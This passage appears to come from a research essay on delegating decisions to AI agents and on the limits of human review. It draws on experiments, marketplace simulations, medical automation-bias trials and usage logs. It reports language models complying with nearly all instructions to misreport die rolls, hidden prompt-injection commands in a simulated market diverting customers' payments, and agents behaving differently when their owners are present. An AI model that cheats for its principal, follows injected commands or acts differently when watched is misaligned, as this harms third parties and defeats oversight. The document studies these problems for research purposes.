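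Time pressure may explain some of the gap too. The AI took more than ten seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds for a proposal. Players using the Advisor or the Coach had to read the advice and decide in the time that remained, while those using the Delegate had nothing left to do.

The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument about control. People kept decisions for themselves when they could, and as a game went on they turned to the AI less often when deciding whether to accept an offer. This probably cost them money, but they did not know it, because the researchers deliberately did not tell them that the AI bargained better than people do. A company that tracked its negotiators' results might find out, and it could then stop them from editing the agent's offers, even if they wanted to keep doing so. People's reluctance to delegate therefore protects human control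 only if they are the ones who choose whether to delegate.

The cost might also be smaller than it looks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, even swaps can show good faith and build trust between people who will deal with each other again. Trust could bring the players little, because they were strangers using cartoon names and had no further dealings after the game. Outside the game, a supplier who has accepted poor terms from a customer's agent can take his business elsewhere the next year.

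### Gains for the people who did not delegate

In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm that keeps human review loses customers to a rival that drops it. In the bargaining experiment, by contrast, players who never let the Delegate make a proposal still earned 22% more than players in the earlier groups without AI. They also earned slightly more than those in the same games who used it.

People who kept making their own decisions could share the gains from their neighbours' agents because a trade goes ahead only if it suits both sides. When an agent finds a better swap for its principal, the swap is usually better for the other party too. This weakens the pressure on them to delegate too. The same would not hold for the forty people applying for one flat, because a faster agent there only changes who gets it.

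The evidence for this benefit is weaker than for the group's gain. The probability of seeing it by chance is 5.4%, or 16% after correction. Zhu and colleagues suspect that self-selection explains at least part of it, because the people who refused the Advisor did no better than the earlier groups, even though their games had just as many good AI proposals. The players also did not know that an AI had written some of the offers, and might have been warier of a bold proposal if they had.

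### Vague instructions and dishonest results

Chip trading gives an agent little opportunity to lie. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied tasks in which people could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every spot they reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported a six every time earned 25 cents more than someone who reported honestly.

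In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own die rolls told the truth. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. One group wrote a rule for each number the die could show, and about 75% wrote honest rules rather than, for example, having the program report a two as a six. A second group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and only about 15% chose full accuracy.

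In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty under each method was almost the same as before. The classification is strict, since it counts even a slight turn of the dial towards profit as partial cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with cheating. Writing "if 2, report 6" makes it hard to think of oneself as honest, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This gives owners a reason other than laziness or trust to stop reviewing. Suppose the householder by the river tells her agent to get the lowest premium it can, and the agent leaves an old flood claim off the application. She never asked it to lie, and she will find that easier to keep believing if she doesn't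 read the form. Meaningful human control requires someone who can answer for the result, and an owner who profits from not knowing has a motive to avoid being that person.

### Human agents who refuse

People mostly instruct today's personal agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people each write instructions for the die task, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate among people who wrote explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that the writers asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

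The researchers paid human agents to follow their instructions, but many of those told to cheat as much as possible reported the true rolls anyway. Among the AI agents, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. This time, people wanted machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a human agent to declare 85%. Language models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

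A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent may therefore remove a safeguard it never listed, because the clerk could refuse to file a false return. The accountant who checked the return could also refuse. This supports, on a very small scale, Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

Developers can teach or instruct a model to refuse. Köbis and colleagues added three messages of increasing firmness, either to the model's background instructions or to the end of the principal's request. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the request, worked best. General reminders about honesty changed GPT-4's behaviour but left the three newer models mostly compliant in the die task. A ban written for one task is of limited use for a personal agent, which might handle tasks as different as insurance forms and tax returns.

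These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about agents on sale in 2026. The findings about principals may hold for longer because they concern people. In a further study, principals who chose an agent after seeing a record of its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In terms of Hendrycks's argument about natural selection, these principals selected agents that cheated on their behalf, which is different from selecting agents that deceive their principals.

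After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. As in the bargaining game, many people did not want to give up the decision. But reporting ten die rolls takes very little time, so this preference may not extend to longer tasks, such as spending an evening comparing insurance policies.

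### Agents that keep a group to its plan

Delegation can also increase cooperation. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), using a game like the one about the flood barrier. Groups reached the target for their common fund more often when their members chose artificial agents to play the whole game for them.

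The researchers think the agents worked as a commitment, as in the formal model of this game. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people.

This result seems to conflict with the die experiments, where delegation made people less honest. The incentives explain much of the difference. A principal who inflates her die rolls gains money at the experimenter's expense, but one whose agent pays too little into the fund may lose everything, along with the rest of her group. Delegation made people more comfortable with a profitable lie in the die experiments, while here it kept them from reconsidering a sensible plan.

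Even simple agents can have such effects. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped people in a network coordinate.

### Markets where both sides use agents

So far the agents have dealt mainly with people or with a handful of other agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents acted for customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes from 300 Mexican restaurants, along with amenities such as parking or live music. A second market was for building contractors' services. Language models invented much of the data, and the agents had no human owners.

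The researchers measured how much each customer gained from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set V at twice the average price of the items. For a meal that usually costs $20, a customer who finds a suitable restaurant at $18 gains $22. If the agent buys the same meal from a restaurant without the parking she asked for, she loses $18.

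When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest suitable menu without asking about amenities. Agents can evidently get useful information by questioning one another, which supports the hope that they will reduce transaction costs.

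As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. An agent's owner might assume it had compared 100 restaurants when it had contacted only a handful.

The agents also favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market, and they hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent that never waits for a second offer may miss a better one, though taking the first does the customer no harm if the offers are equally good.

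This finding bears on the claim that competition pushes people out of decisions. If customers' agents buy from whoever answers first, a restaurant whose manager approves each offer will lose sales to one whose agent replies at once, even if the manager's offer is cheaper. The travel companies that check their quotations would lose sales for the same reason. Here the pressure comes from a flaw in the buyers' agents, and it would exist even if no human customer cared about speed.

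It may also be easy to remove. Owners could tell their agents to wait for three offers, or a marketplace could hold all offers for a fixed time and deliver them together. Budish and colleagues proposed a similar delay for share trading, of about a tenth of a second. Someone ordering a new roof can wait a day, which would give the contractor time to have a person check the price.

Some models were also easy to manipulate. Businesses in the simulation added false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. The hidden commands, a technique known as prompt injection, were written to look like instructions to the AI. They often diverted every payment from customers whose agents ran on GPT-4o or on two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tricks. All these models have newer successors, so the differences between models matter more here than the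 result for any one of them. Two customers with the same request and budget could get very different results because their agents ran on different models, which they may not have chosen themselves.

### Whether owners of weaker agents notice

Agents can differ because of their owners, their instructions or the companies that supply them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) summarises two experiments on the effects of owners and instructions. Alex Imas and colleagues had different people write instructions for the same model. The agents' results reflected and amplified the differences between these people. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents, which took part in 182,812 negotiations with each other. They also found that the strategy in the instructions mattered a great deal.

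These results suggest that giving a tenant and her landlord the same personal agent would not put them on equal terms if the landlord knew better what to ask for.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of the model itself, with real people and real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The company turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave every participant $100 to spend. The agents bargained on the office's messaging system for a week, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

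The employees later carried out the deals made in this market, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company ran three other versions for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus.

People with the stronger model made about two more deals each than people with the weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker model did. In the real market, the average participant made between two and three sales and about as many purchases. At that rate, the weaker model's prices would have cost that participant roughly $14, not counting missed deals.

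Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is not as good as the evidence for the disadvantage itself. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. But only 28 of those who ranked their results had used a different model in each of the two mixed markets, and 17 of them preferred the stronger model's results while 11 preferred the weaker model's. This sample is too small to show whether people could tell the difference. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no real preference, and a 17 to 11 split would also be unsurprising if 70% of people could tell.

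Ordinary owners would probably find it harder, because the participants saw the results of all four markets side by side before ranking them, although they did not know which models had produced them. An ordinary owner whose agent sold her bicycle for $38 would not see the sale at $65.

If owners do not readily notice their losses from a weaker agent, unequal agents will affect households and firms differently, because competitive pressure depends on visible losses. A household with a weak agent will pay a little too much for years and feel no pressure to change. A firm that makes thousands of similar purchases can compare its costs with its rivals' and will learn that it needs a better agent, or that its staff should stop interfering with the one it has.

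Telling the agent to bargain hard did not produce a clear benefit in Anthropic's trial, which seems to contradict Imas and Vaccaro. The results may differ because Anthropic wrote the instructions itself, from a short interview, which probably evened out some of the differences between participants. Anthropic also sells both models and has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having, although it openly acknowledged that the sample was small and that all the volunteers were its employees.

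In the trial, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a purchase that an approval prompt would probably have prevented. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but Anthropic said it did not recommend running agents without human intervention outside an experiment. The owner's absence may also affect what an agent does. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how a user's presence changes an agent's conduct in negotiations, and the researchers warn that the misbehaviour they found could harm people if it arose in agents on the market.

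### What short games leave out

The experiments were too short to show whether people who delegate lose skills or form habits. Three bargaining games took less than an hour, and Anthropic's market lasted a week. People are unlikely to lose the ability to compare insurance policies or recognize a fair price in that time. The bargaining players used the AI less for some decisions as a game went on, but they had only nine turns to learn whether they could trust it. An owner whose agent has made no visible mistake for a year has much more reason to stop checking it.

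The stakes were also small, and it is hard to say whether larger ones would make people delegate more or less. Someone negotiating a salary might insist on approving every message, or she might let the best available agent negotiate without her. In the die task, a lie earned at most 25 cents and carried no risk of punishment. A false tax return could save thousands and lead to prosecution, so both the honest majority and the dishonest one might behave differently outside the laboratory.

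Participants in a paid study have agreed to spend their time on its task and have no other work waiting, so they gain little by delegating it. This probably leads them to keep more decisions than they would at home. Owners of personal agents, by contrast, bought them to spend less time on renewals and refunds.

None of the experiments made participants choose between keeping human review and keeping their customers. The simulated market shows how such pressure could arise, but its businesses had no human managers who might give in to it. Testing whether this pressure leads people to give up review would require groups that compete over many rounds, can lose customers, and must spend significant time on every decision a person checks.

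Players could also easily go back to making their own decisions. A bargaining player who disliked the Delegate could play the next turn herself, with the rules still fresh in her mind and two other players obliged to consider her offer. A householder who takes back her insurance decisions after five years has neither advantage.

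## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

A householder who has not compared insurance policies for five years may still approve her agent's choice every year. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. People who only watch a process get out of practice at running it, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

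She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. They could draw on those skills for years, but the next generation of supervisors would never acquire them. Similarly, most people who handed their insurance to an agent in 2026 had bought policies themselves, but someone who gets her first agent at eighteen may never learn what an excess is.

### Missed errors and bad advice

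Later researchers measured how often supervisors fail, which Bainbridge had not done. They studied the problem as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Kathleen Mosier and colleagues with dividing it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person abandons a correct judgement because the machine gave a wrong one. The woman on the train who did not notice the missing flood cover made an omission error. She would have made a commission error if she had meant to insist on flood cover but gave it up because her agent advised that the river was no danger.

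Commission errors are easier to count than omissions. Researchers ask people a question, show them the machine's answer and ask again, then count the correct answers that people gave up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recommends this method because it excludes other causes of error. But owners of personal agents rarely work out their own answer before they see the agent's. Most of their mistakes will probably be omissions, which this method does not detect.

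The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction, making a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at West Point, the United States Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment covered only commission errors, so it does not show how much either group would have missed.

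### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard review of whether people and AI do better together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and expresses each as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

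On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 where the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. Combining the two also worsened performance on making decisions and improved it on creating content.

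An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agent gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and its reviewer would get 80 right by herself. She catches 4 of its 10 errors but also overturns 8 of its correct decisions, so together they get 86 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the agent would. If the next version of the agent makes only 2 errors in 100 and she catches errors and overturns correct decisions at the same rates, she will catch about one error and overturn about nine correct decisions. Together they will get about 90 right, while the agent alone would get 98.

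These experiments mostly used older systems that sorted things into categories, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that the problem did not disappear. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The results also vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

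A firm that measured such a loss would have a reason to remove its reviewers even if it had no competitors. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that applies the same reasoning to doctors. According to the essay, doctors who oversee AI may make care worse where AI alone is consistently better than they are.

However, counting correct decisions gives every error the same weight. Nine needless refusals might take a householder an afternoon on the telephone to sort out, while the one error she caught might have left her without flood cover. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it lowers the number of correct decisions, if the reviewer catches the most serious mistakes. The averages also do not measure whether anyone could step in if the system started to fail, which is one of the main reasons for keeping a human reviewer.

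### Doctors who receive faulty advice

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence on how people respond to bad advice, because researchers can give physicians bad advice on written cases without endangering a patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

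In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered faulty recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the groups was 14 percentage points. The loss on the three faulty cases would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

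Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the supplied rating was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay on sale. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but would also give radiologists fewer reasons to become suspicious.

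Beginners may gain little from AI explanations that also risk misleading them. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

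Other results are more encouraging. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT IMES, reports that in a study of skin disease, wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, but non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. According to Digital Health Insights, the non-experts' accuracy rose 13.4% when the AI was right and fell 21.1% when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by physicians who did not, so the physicians were apparently not just copying its text. But the trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how many they would have caught.

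People who use personal agents will often be more like the lay participants than the clinicians. They delegate insurance, tax and contracts partly because they are not experts in these areas.

### People who supervise agents

An adviser gives a recommendation, but an agent delivers finished work, and its supervisor has to find mistakes in something she did not make. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent error, which the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

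Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Even when they missed the error, they were usually confident that the work met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that an owner whose agent makes one obvious mistake a year would soon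 become less attentive again.

Personal agents more often work through a browser than through code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants supervised Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a computer. The researchers did not plant errors because the agent made enough on its own.

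In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve finished attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work for someone who returns after it has finished.

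| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of its steps | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9 minutes |

The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not how badly the agent carried out one of its steps.

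Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. People took about 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But the published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, but several said they wouldn't bother to do this in everyday life.

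Even a specialist may catch only a small share of errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialised agents made. The agents caught many of their own and one another's errors. However, a detection rate counts a misread number the same as a more important problem. The human noticed, for example, that the measurements had drifted towards one structure of the material at the expense of another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias.

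Supervision had a clearer benefit in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which used websites designed to trick visitors, for instance with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page, so they were better at noticing a strange action than an option the agent had ignored.

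### Whether reviewers lose the skill

These studies lasted hours, too short to test Bainbridge's warning about what happens over years. The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, doctors used the system or worked without it depending on the date of the appointment.

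The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors started using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, doctors became worse at finding adenomas without it within a few months.

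But nobody randomly assigned the doctors' exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centres performed far more colonoscopies after introducing AI, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI, about 25%, was also lower than the rate before anyone used it. AI could have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or adenomas could have been less common among the later patients.

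Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost a habit more than a skill. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less actively when there is no box. They could recover the habit of searching in a few weeks, but might need years to relearn how to recognise a rare growth. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which they had lost, although the difference determines how easily people could take the work back from AI. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested both groups without it, would provide much better evidence.

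### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required officials to have discretion to overrule the machine, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

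Green argued that research on automation bias and related failures suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that requiring a person to be present makes a flawed system easier to defend. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. Critics might have stopped the purchase, but the agency can overcome their objections by answering that an official makes every final decision. If the official then approves most of the false accusations, the agency and the software's developer can blame her for failing to catch them, even though she had little power to correct the system.

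His argument also applies to approval prompts. A company that sells agents can point out that the customer confirmed every purchase, even if it designed a prompt that most customers could not properly evaluate. By the standard of meaningful human control, holding the customer responsible would be unfair, because such a prompt does not give her enough understanding of what she is approving.

Green proposed that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system. He did not want governments to remove people and let the software run. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency and assumes that researchers can find out when oversight works.

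### Conditions under which review works

The experiments support several such conditions, though not equally well. The strongest finding in the meta-analysis is that the reviewer should be better than the system at the decision or have information it lacks. A householder can meet this condition if she knows that her street floods, since her agent may lack that information. She is much less likely to meet it when the agent compares the small print of 30 policies.

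The owner should also form her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the timing of independent judgements among the things that a human–AI team should settle in advance. An owner who must reach her own decision first saves little work by delegating it, so she could reasonably do this for a sample of decisions, or only for the most important ones.

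Reviewers need to be able to spot mistakes with reasonable effort. Participants readily dealt with code that failed its checks but missed most of the silent errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and explanations raised it only to 63.9%, not a significant improvement.

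Warnings about particular cases may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, in which ChatGPT-5.1's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. These physicians were partly relying on the other models' ratings to decide when to distrust ChatGPT, so an error that all the models shared could still get a green light.

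Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when participants received both explanations and feedback on results, and tended to do worse when participants received explanations without feedback. The paper describes the benefit of feedback as tentative. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier work had performed, though practice may account for some of the improvement. A householder can see how a restaurant booking turned out that same evening, but she may wait twenty years to find out whether she chose the right flood cover.

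People can also start reviewing before the agent has finished. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. The interviews did not measure how many errors these practices prevent, but a limit set in advance does not depend on anyone paying attention later.

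Finally, reviewers need enough time. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many mistakes. The employee at the travel company approves 600 quotations a day. If each check took 10.8 minutes, the time successful reviewers spent on a programming task, 600 checks would take 108 hours, or a full working day for thirteen or fourteen people. Quotations are simpler than code, but even at two minutes each they would take 20 hours.

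## Usage records and surveys

Participants in a study of review know they are expected to look for mistakes, whereas the travel company's employee with 600 quotations to approve and the householder with an insurance renewal decide for themselves how carefully to check. Companies that run agents can observe some of these choices because their systems log when a user approves an action, interrupts the agent or turns off approval prompts. Summaries of these logs cover far more people than any experiment, but the companies choose what to count and have a commercial interest in the results.

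### From approving to interrupting

The most detailed record covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked permission for each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people who signed up after 19 September 2025 by their number of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 used it over 40% of the time.

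This could mean that users are reviewing the agent's work less, but experienced users also interrupted it more often. Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run without approving each step, interrupting becomes their main way of correcting it. If they had just stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less, not more.

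People interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns, compared with just under 2% for beginners.

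The averages also don't show that people watch the sessions they auto-approve. Suppose experienced users auto-approve four of every ten sessions, and all ten are equally long. They would interrupt 9% of turns overall if they interrupted 9% in every session, or if they interrupted 15% in the six sessions with approval prompts and none in the other four.

Comparing beginners with veterans is not the same as following one person over time. A user would need about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months before Anthropic published its study, and people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then. Everyone also started with approval prompts on, so some of the shift towards auto-approve may just be people setting up the product as they like it.

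Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. People may sensibly intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. But the logs don't record how many mistakes the staff missed, so they can't show whether the drop reflects sensible trust or neglect.

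Supervision now depends partly on the agent itself. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested was overconfident.

Most of this work is also brief. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. This counts against the idea that owners hand over everything they can as soon as they can, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that customers could give its models more freedom.

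Programming is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can test the code, compare it with the previous version and undo a change before anyone else sees it. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The householder by the river has no test to show whether her policy is sound. She could switch off her prompts as readily as a programmer does, but she would not have the programmer's ways of noticing problems.

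Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving each step is least practical. Both percentages are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. This figure covers only whether a single action can be undone, not whether the customer's staff could go back to doing the job without the agent.

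### How often people say yes

Anthropic has published two figures for how often people approve Claude Code's requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic gave no sample size or period for either. If both count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. People may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

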